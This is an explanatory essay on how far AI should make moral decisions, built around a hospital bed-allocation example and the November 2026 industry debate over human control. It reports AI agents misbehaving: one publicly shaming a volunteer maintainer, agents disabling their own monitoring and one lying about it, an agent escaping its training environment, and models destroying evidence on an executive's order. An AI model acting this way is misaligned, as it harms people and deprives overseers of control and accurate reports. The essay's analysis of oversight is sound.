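### Does following a machine's advice soften the punishment?

People who involve a machine may also hope that others will blame them less. Researchers can measure how people assign blame, regardless of who deserves it.

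In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a carbon-offset program. Some had read advice favoring one option, written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans learned what these people had chosen and what kind of advice they had received, and could each spend up to 20 points to punish each person. Every point spent took three points from the person being punished.

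Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish person who had received no advice, 4.34 punishing one who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 punishing one who had ignored advice to be generous. Whether a human or an AI had written the advice made almost no difference. Evaluators spent 4.35 points punishing someone who had followed selfish advice written by a human, and 4.33 when the AI had written it. The experiment was large enough that a true difference of much more than a third of a point between the two is unlikely.

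Evaluators thought selfish people who had followed an AI's advice were more responsible than those who had followed a human's, yet oddly didn't punish them more. The question asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser, so some may have given the person a larger share only because they thought a machine couldn't bear any.

Evaluators were lenient partly to reward people for following advice at all. They spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had rejected selfish advice than on punishing generous people who had received none, although rejecting it was presumably to their credit. But advice changed the punishment of selfish choices more than three times as much, so evaluators weren't only rewarding obedience.

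Dr. Goodwill's colleagues might therefore judge her less harshly for giving the last bed to a friend if a program had recommended it. A doctor who wanted an excuse could keep asking a chatbot until it gave her one. But Leib and colleagues' participants hadn't sought the advice they received, and evaluators might be less forgiving of someone who had.

### Advisers and deciders

People might blame a person less for failing to stop a machine's choice than for making the choice herself on the machine's advice. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues tested this in *Capable but Amoral?* (2022) with 428 people who played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, knowing that people on the ground might die. Others had to choose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Participants had thirty seconds for each decision. In one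 version, a human or AI expert recommended an option. In the other, the expert chose an option and the participant could veto it.

Afterward, participants rated each party's moral responsibility on a scale from one to seven. They gave the human expert 4.39, the AI 2.64, the AI's programmer 3.69, and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves equally responsible whether they had worked with a human or an AI.

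Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that some of the responsibility moves from the AI to the people who make and sell it. That is plausible, but they asked about programmers and sellers when the expert was an AI and not about whoever had trained or hired the human expert, so their method can't show how much of the difference is specific to machines.

These ratings were almost the same whether the expert advised or decided. But participants could always overrule the expert, and they were told during the simulation that they were responsible in either case. Tolmeijer and colleagues think the results could change if nobody could overrule the machine.

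Participants trusted the AI less than the human expert morally but thought it more capable. They made four decisions with each expert. In the third, they rejected the AI's choice 39 percent of the time and the human's 46 percent of the time. In the fourth, the rates were 38 and 43 percent. People can therefore follow a machine more readily than a person while thinking it less responsible for the result.

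### Do people accept machines in moral roles?

People may follow a machine in a simulation without wanting one to make moral decisions. In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in areas such as law and medicine, and preferred humans to make them.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) argues that this aversion depends on the machine's role. A company might use an AI to decide what counts as fair treatment of workers, or it might adopt an outside standard and use the AI only to check that its suppliers meet it. The paper calls the second role *moral compliance*.

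In four of five studies, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of compliance, then rated the company or their interest in buying from it. They consistently preferred the company with the AI. The difference was small for athletic shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale) and larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21). Participants in the bank study also thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives, which the researchers believe explains the preference.

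Their next study cast some doubt on this explanation. They told some participants that the AI or human had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If motives explained the preference, this information should have removed it, but the AI's advantage stayed the same. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the study wasn't a clean test of the explanation.

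The human in these studies was often an executive, and participants read that executives' pay depended on profits, so almost anyone would have seemed more neutral. In the fifth study, the researchers dropped the word "executive," gave the human a name, and asked 302 people directly whether the AI or the human would produce more ethical results. On a scale where 100 meant a complete preference for the AI, the average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making moral decisions. As predicted, people were more willing to accept an AI as a checker than as a decision-maker, but on average they didn't prefer it in either role.

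The reason they gave for trusting an AI checker, that it has no bonus to protect, is also incomplete, because the people who give it instructions may have one. The models in Rivasseau's test were doing something like compliance work, and most of them destroyed evidence when the chief executive asked. A company that wanted an honest AI checker would have to prevent the executives being checked from giving it orders.

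### Does moral skill fade without practice?

These experiments measured what people did or thought within a single session. A slower and possibly worse effect is that people may become less able to make moral decisions if machines make most of them. The ethicist Brian Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

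The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applied it to soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and extended it to other parts of life in 2015. She starts from Aristotle's view that nobody is born virtuous. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. With practice, the child learns whom to tell, when, and how much. A person can have this skill and still not be virtuous, because she may fail to use it or use it for the wrong reasons. But without the skill, even someone who wants to do right will often fail. Vallor concludes that if machines take over the situations in which soldiers learn to use force ethically, soldiers may never acquire the skill or the virtues that depend on it. She thinks this could happen even if a human stays on the loop, because watching a machine decide doesn't give soldiers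 the same practice as deciding themselves.

At the hospital, the danger may be greater for junior doctors than for Dr. Goodwill. She has been choosing between patients for years, but a doctor who trains after the program is introduced might never have to. That doctor would be badly prepared when the program fails and would find it hard to notice unfair rankings.

Vallor recognizes that whether any particular technology has this effect is an empirical question. Much of the support for her argument comes from comparisons with other kinds of work. HMI's *TWCF Project Description*, from a research project at the Australian National University, starts from the claim that in other fields, automating a task makes people worse at it, and asks whether the same is true of moral judgment. Factory machines made some machinists' skills less valuable, but Vallor also notes that computers freed many office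 workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. A program that handled the easy bed assignments might similarly leave doctors more time for the hard ones, though they may need practice on easy cases before they can manage hard ones.

Köbis and colleagues' experiments are not evidence of deskilling. The people who set the dial to profit knew how to report a die roll honestly, and 95 percent of similar people did so when they had to report it themselves. The situation changed their conduct, and the change could presumably be reversed. If Aristotle is right about habit, years of turning such dials might affect someone's character, but a single session can't show whether that happens.

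Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by eroding the skills of individuals. The hospital's doctors might all remain good at moral reasoning, for example, while the hospital closes its bed committee because the program has left it with nothing to do. If the program then turned out to be unfair, nobody would have the job of discussing what should replace it.

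A population's conduct could also change without anyone becoming less moral. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. Each person's preferences stay fixed, but moral AI agents change how well people with different preferences do, so some preferences become more common and others rarer. The model doesn't show that this is happening.

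Researchers could test Vallor's claim directly by following junior doctors for several years at hospitals with and without a bed program, then giving both groups the same cases to decide unaided. They could check, for instance, how many doctors in each group noticed that a ranking penalized patients who needed interpreters. A hospital that didn't want to wait for the results could have its junior doctors rank some patients before seeing the program's answer, then discuss the differences with Dr. Goodwill. This would take a few minutes per case and give them the practice and guidance that Vallor thinks virtue requires.

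## How far should machines act without a person's approval?

A hospital that has its junior doctors rank patients for practice must still decide when the bed program can act without waiting for them. A patient who arrives at three in the morning unable to breathe may need a bed at once, and nobody wants a doctor to approve every change to an outpatient appointment. Four policies have serious defenders:

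- a person approves every morally serious act;
- the machine acts within a fixed mandate, and a named person answers for it;
- the machine gets more autonomy as it proves reliable;
- people hand over authority wherever machines are demonstrably better.

### Approval for every serious act

Requiring a person to approve each of the machine's decisions has a combination of benefits that no other policy offers. Because she judges each patient's claim herself, she can explain the decision to the family, stop a mistake before it does harm, and keep her moral skills in practice.

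Programs can make too many decisions for people to check each one carefully. Suppose the hospital's programs make 300 morally serious decisions a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25 hours, more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. One person would have about a minute and a half for each and would soon click "confirm" out of habit. Even a careful reviewer can add more errors than she removes if the program is accurate.

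The hospital would also have to sort the serious decisions from the rest, and with so many decisions to sort, it would probably use a machine. Any moral question the machine missed would then never reach a person. So this policy works best where serious decisions are few, easy to recognize, and able to wait.

### A mandate with a name on it

An AI agent built on the OpenClaw platform submitted code to Matplotlib, a software library that volunteers maintain. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

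Adam Schiavi, a neurological intensive care specialist at Johns Hopkins, tells this story in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece from March 2026. He proposes a system of *authorized agency* with four parts:

- The **authority envelope** specifies what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. "The agent can use email" is too vague.
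- The **human-of-record** is a publicly named person who authorized the envelope and answers for the agent, even if it acts outside the envelope.
- **Interrupt authority** is that person's right to pause or disable the agent without any penalty from the institution.
- The **answerability chain** is a traceable path from the agent's action back to the person who authorized it.

The bed program's envelope might let it assign beds overnight when one patient's medical need is clearly greater, require it to wake the doctor on call when patients' needs are nearly equal, and forbid it to cancel operations. Dr. Goodwill would be the human-of-record and could switch the program off at any hour without having to justify the cost to the finance director.

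Schiavi wants to prevent what he calls "responsibility laundering," in which people blame a bot for what they set it up to do. He thinks legal personhood for machines would make such laundering easier. He also draws on "moral residue" from clinical ethics, the sense of responsibility that stays with a doctor after a justified decision that left some obligation unmet. He thinks a person has to bear this residue, even if a machine can write that it feels regret.

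The human-of-record could easily become a moral crumple zone. Schiavi guards against this by insisting that she have real authority, but he also makes her answerable when the agent breaks its limits, which could result from a defect that only the developer could have found. It would be fair to expect Dr. Goodwill to explain such a failure and help put it right, but not to blame her for it. Unlike the tracing condition for meaningful human control, the proposal also doesn't expressly require her to understand the program. And her power to interrupt the agent helps only if she finds out in time, which is difficult when an agent can publish a blog post in seconds.

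### Autonomy that grows with trust

The hospital could give the program limited authority at first and expand it over time. The program might only advise for the first six months, then assign beds in clear cases, then handle closer ones. Hospitals train surgeons similarly, having them assist before they operate alone. The policy is attractive because no one has to decide now how far machines can ever be trusted.

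Anthropic plans to treat its own models this way. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith expect to give Claude more room for independent judgment as people develop better tools for verifying and communicating with it. They describe the present limits as a stage in a relationship, not as permanent.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a related rule for the whole industry. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

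A track record is much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. If the program has made 300 decisions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 percent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is three divided by the number of error-free cases.) To show that it makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions, the hospital would need about 30,000 decisions with none. It might collect that many decisions about appointments, but hardly that many about who gets the last ventilator. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, that the software stays the same, and that staff recognize errors.

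Someone also has to judge whether the machine has earned more autonomy. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do say the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit may be close, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

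### Handing over where machines do better

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) describes the case for giving machines more control. Proponents say that once AI is demonstrably better than people at work such as curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of that work. They make a similar argument about driving, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

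This argument is serious because keeping a worse decision-maker in charge can kill people. If a hospital's doctors miss bleeds that a program would have found, the hospital can't defend itself just by saying that a human looked at every scan.

But "demonstrably better" is a demanding condition. Researchers need an agreed standard for a good decision, and they have to test the machine under the conditions in which people will use it. They also need to compare it with the best alternative, which may be a person working with the machine. A program that reads scans could meet this condition, because a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. Researchers can't show that the bed program makes a better choice between Webster and Suarez than Dr. Goodwill does, because Scully, Goldberg and Sade don't agree on which choice is better.

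A handover may also be hard to reverse. After ten years, the hospital may have no doctors who can do the program's job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies without any sudden takeover by machines. As AI replaces human labor and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, people could lose influence over all three, and controls such as voting and consumer choice would weaken. Each hospital, bank and ministry could have good evidence for its own handover, but that evidence would not show the combined effect.

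### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should act without human approval. On November 25, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems "rather than fighting to retain control," and think this would often be the right choice. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and gave no numbers, so the report is better evidence that the view exists at Anthropic than of how common it is there.

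Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly. But he also said that people would often want to "stay in charge," even at the price of worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

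Executives at rival companies had already attacked the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits or is a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He calls it "lazy thinking" to treat such a future as inevitable, and he wants technology that gives everyone more agency.

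Altman said that if curing cancer means "you are going to lose all agency and control," that is "a terrible sales pitch," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), an AFP report. His colleague Dean Ball had complained in October of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they sense that the change is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. The same distinction applies to Mills's report, since an employee who expects a handover may not welcome it.

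Amodei replied to Axios on the day the article appeared. He denied believing that people should surrender their free will to AI and called it "absurd to suggest that I do." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting.

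Amodei's main point was that AI governing people differs from AI completing a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had used almost the same words earlier that month about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei said he had mixed views on AI autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He wrote that more autonomy there is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), but that some uses may need to slow down or stop.

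The distinction answers part of the criticism. Amodei's February remark is consistent with it if he meant tasks like driving. The economy he described in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding what people get is a large part of governing them. He presented that economy as only one possibility, though, and said decisions about what people get could be derived from human values. AFP notes that his reply didn't address these earlier remarks.

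The distinction is also less clear in practice than driving and drug design suggest. When a program assigns hospital beds, it is doing a task, but it also decides which citizens get a scarce public good. A useful test is who sets the rule and who can change it. If a hospital committee writes the rule and can replace it, the program is only doing a task. But if the program adjusts the rule as it learns, and the committee no longer understands the rule well enough to object, the program is governing patients in a small way, even if nobody decided that it should.

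Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. The charge is partly fair, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all sell systems that do more and more work without people. But OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped from its isolated training environment. Five days after Amodei's reply, the company also proposed its industry-wide limits.

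In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

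Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's proposed waiting periods hopelessly weak. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. If six more generations of Claude followed once AI began to improve itself, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a small experimental step and thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

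*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody voted for the project of building machines to replace people, so a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with it. The objection applies to OpenAI and Meta as much as to Anthropic. All three say people should stay in control, but the public hasn't had much say in what they build.

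### When nobody can verify a machine's values

Askell and Carlsmith give a reason for restricting even a machine that may be good. They want Claude to be "broadly safe," which mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. People can't yet verify whether a model's values are good, so they consider what happens in each of four cases:

| | The machine accepts oversight | The machine may resist oversight |
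|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People lose very little | People may avoid catastrophe, but only by luck |
| **Its values are bad** | People can avert disasters | The result could be catastrophic |

Accepting oversight loses little in the top row and prevents a great deal of harm in the bottom row. Nobody knows which row describes a given model, so the model should accept oversight. Askell and Carlsmith hope that a model with good values would make the same choice in their position.

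How strong the argument is depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's values are bad, *D* the harm it would then do, *q* the share of that harm that oversight would prevent, and *c* the cost of accepting oversight if its values are good. Accepting oversight is better on average if

*p* × *q* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of having bad values, and oversight would prevent half the resulting harm. If that harm is 1,000 times the loss from oversight, the expected benefit of oversight is about five times the expected loss. If the harm is only ten times the loss, the expected loss is about twenty times the expected benefit. The argument for oversight is therefore convincing for a machine that could do enormous damage and much less so for one that only reschedules appointments.

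A model that accepts oversight lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, but it can still do a great deal without prior approval. So the table mainly supports something like Schiavi's interrupt authority. Requiring a person to approve each decision in advance would need a further argument, for example that the harm would be done before anyone could interrupt.

### Bad overseers and costly delays

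The table leaves out the possibility that the overseers are corrupt or mistaken. If they are, a perfectly obedient machine will help them do wrong, however good its own values. Askell and Carlsmith call a machine that submits to correction *corrigible*, and they admit that "a fully corrigible AI is dangerous" because its good conduct would depend on the goodness of the people controlling it.

Anthropic's solution is to let Claude object and decline to take part in something abhorrent, but not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent legitimate overseers from stopping it. If somebody steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making, Claude no longer has to support that person's efforts to control it.

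Suppose the finance director tells the bed program to rank uninsured patients last. If the program refuses, the staff still make the decision, and the director has to find a person willing to carry out the order. If the program pretends to obey but uses its own ranking, it takes the decision away from everyone. That might help Suarez this time, but the staff couldn't correct the secret ranking if it were the unjust one.

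This compromise is sensible but doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that decides which orders are clearly unethical, or which overseers are legitimate, relies on values that nobody has verified. Refusal also prevents less harm than resistance would, because the director can buy a more obedient program. And models may fail to refuse when they should, as most did in Rivasseau's test.

The second objection is that the loss from oversight, *c*, grows as machines improve. If a program would save one more patient in every hundred than the doctors do, a hospital with 2,000 intensive care patients a year loses 20 lives for each year it delays using the program. Askell and Carlsmith concede that they may be imposing restrictions "we would regret if we could better verify Claude's trustworthiness."

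But a more capable machine with bad values could also do more harm, so *D* grows with *c*, and the balance might move either way. Delay is hardest to defend for a narrow task whose results people can measure, because good results also make it less likely that the machine will do harm in that task. The hospital could use the life-saving program as soon as a proper trial had shown that it worked, and still be able to switch it off. The hospital gives up very little by keeping that ability while nobody needs to use it. Most of the 20 lives depend on how quickly the hospital can run the trial.

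### How reliably do current models behave?

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

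These 19 cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because a rate would require the total number of tasks, and OpenAI could publish only the cases it had noticed. A company that publishes its failures may look worse than one that keeps quiet. But one agent that weakens its monitoring and then denies doing so damages a policy of growing autonomy more than many ordinary mistakes would, because the policy depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. The cases also suggest that a written authority envelope isn't enough, because an agent may read an ordinary instruction as permission to go further, so the hospital should also withhold the passwords and permissions that the program would need to exceed its mandate.

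Developers try to give models good values through *alignment training*, which has to work even in situations it didn't cover. In experiments on older Claude models, Anthropic researchers found that it sometimes does (Kutasov et al., *Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

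When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test scores improved but its behavior in separate audits did not. Similarly, if the maker of the hospital's bed program had trained it on the hospital's sample cases, a perfect score on them would be weak evidence of how the program would treat the next unusual patient. The hospital should test it on kinds of cases that the maker hasn't seen.

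The success on fictional dilemmas may not extend far. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. So a good record in one kind of work is a much stronger reason to give a model more autonomy in that work than elsewhere.

### Sorting decisions

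The four policies differ less on particular decisions than their general statements suggest. For each decision, it helps to ask whether people can undo it, how much is at stake, how soon someone must act, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Stakes | Time available | Would people notice an error? | What the four policies support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
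| Moving a routine appointment | Yes | Low | Days | Yes | The machine acts |
| Shocking a failing heart with an implanted defibrillator | No | Life or death | Seconds | Often, from the device's records | The machine acts on rules that people approved beforehand |
| Reading a head scan for bleeding | Only until treatment comes too late | Life or death | Minutes or hours | Usually, but perhaps too late | They disagree |
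| Choosing between Webster and Suarez | Partly | A delay of days | Hours | Experts disagree about what an error would be | A person decides |
| Withdrawing life support | No | Life or death | Usually hours or days | Perhaps never | A person decides |
| Letting AI build its successor without supervision | Perhaps not | Possibly catastrophic | No natural deadline | Perhaps too late | People keep control for now |

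Several of these features depend partly on human choices. An email system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them. A hospital that keeps one bed free overnight gives its doctors more time to think. AI companies create much of their own time pressure by racing each other. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost," which is why it wants rules that bind its rivals too.

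People who favor different policies can reach the same answer for different reasons. Someone who wants approval for every serious act would leave the choice between Webster and Suarez to Dr. Goodwill because a person should judge their claims. Someone who would hand over authority to better machines should also leave it to her, since nobody has shown that a machine chooses better. Both sides of the November dispute offer support for the last row. Wang doubts that people could control AI that improves itself without limits, and Amodei said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. But Wang and Amodei could still disagree about how much supervision is enough. According to AFP, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

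The choice of policy matters most for the head scan, because the stakes are high and people can eventually check the answer. One hospital might have a radiologist approve every reading. Another might let the program clear the easiest scans under a named radiologist's authority, and give it harder ones as its record improved. A third might let it read every scan once a trial had shown that it missed fewer bleeds than radiologists did, whether they worked alone or with its help. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact, so patients have less reason than Webster and Suarez to insist that a person judge their case. The hospitals would mostly disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should check it.
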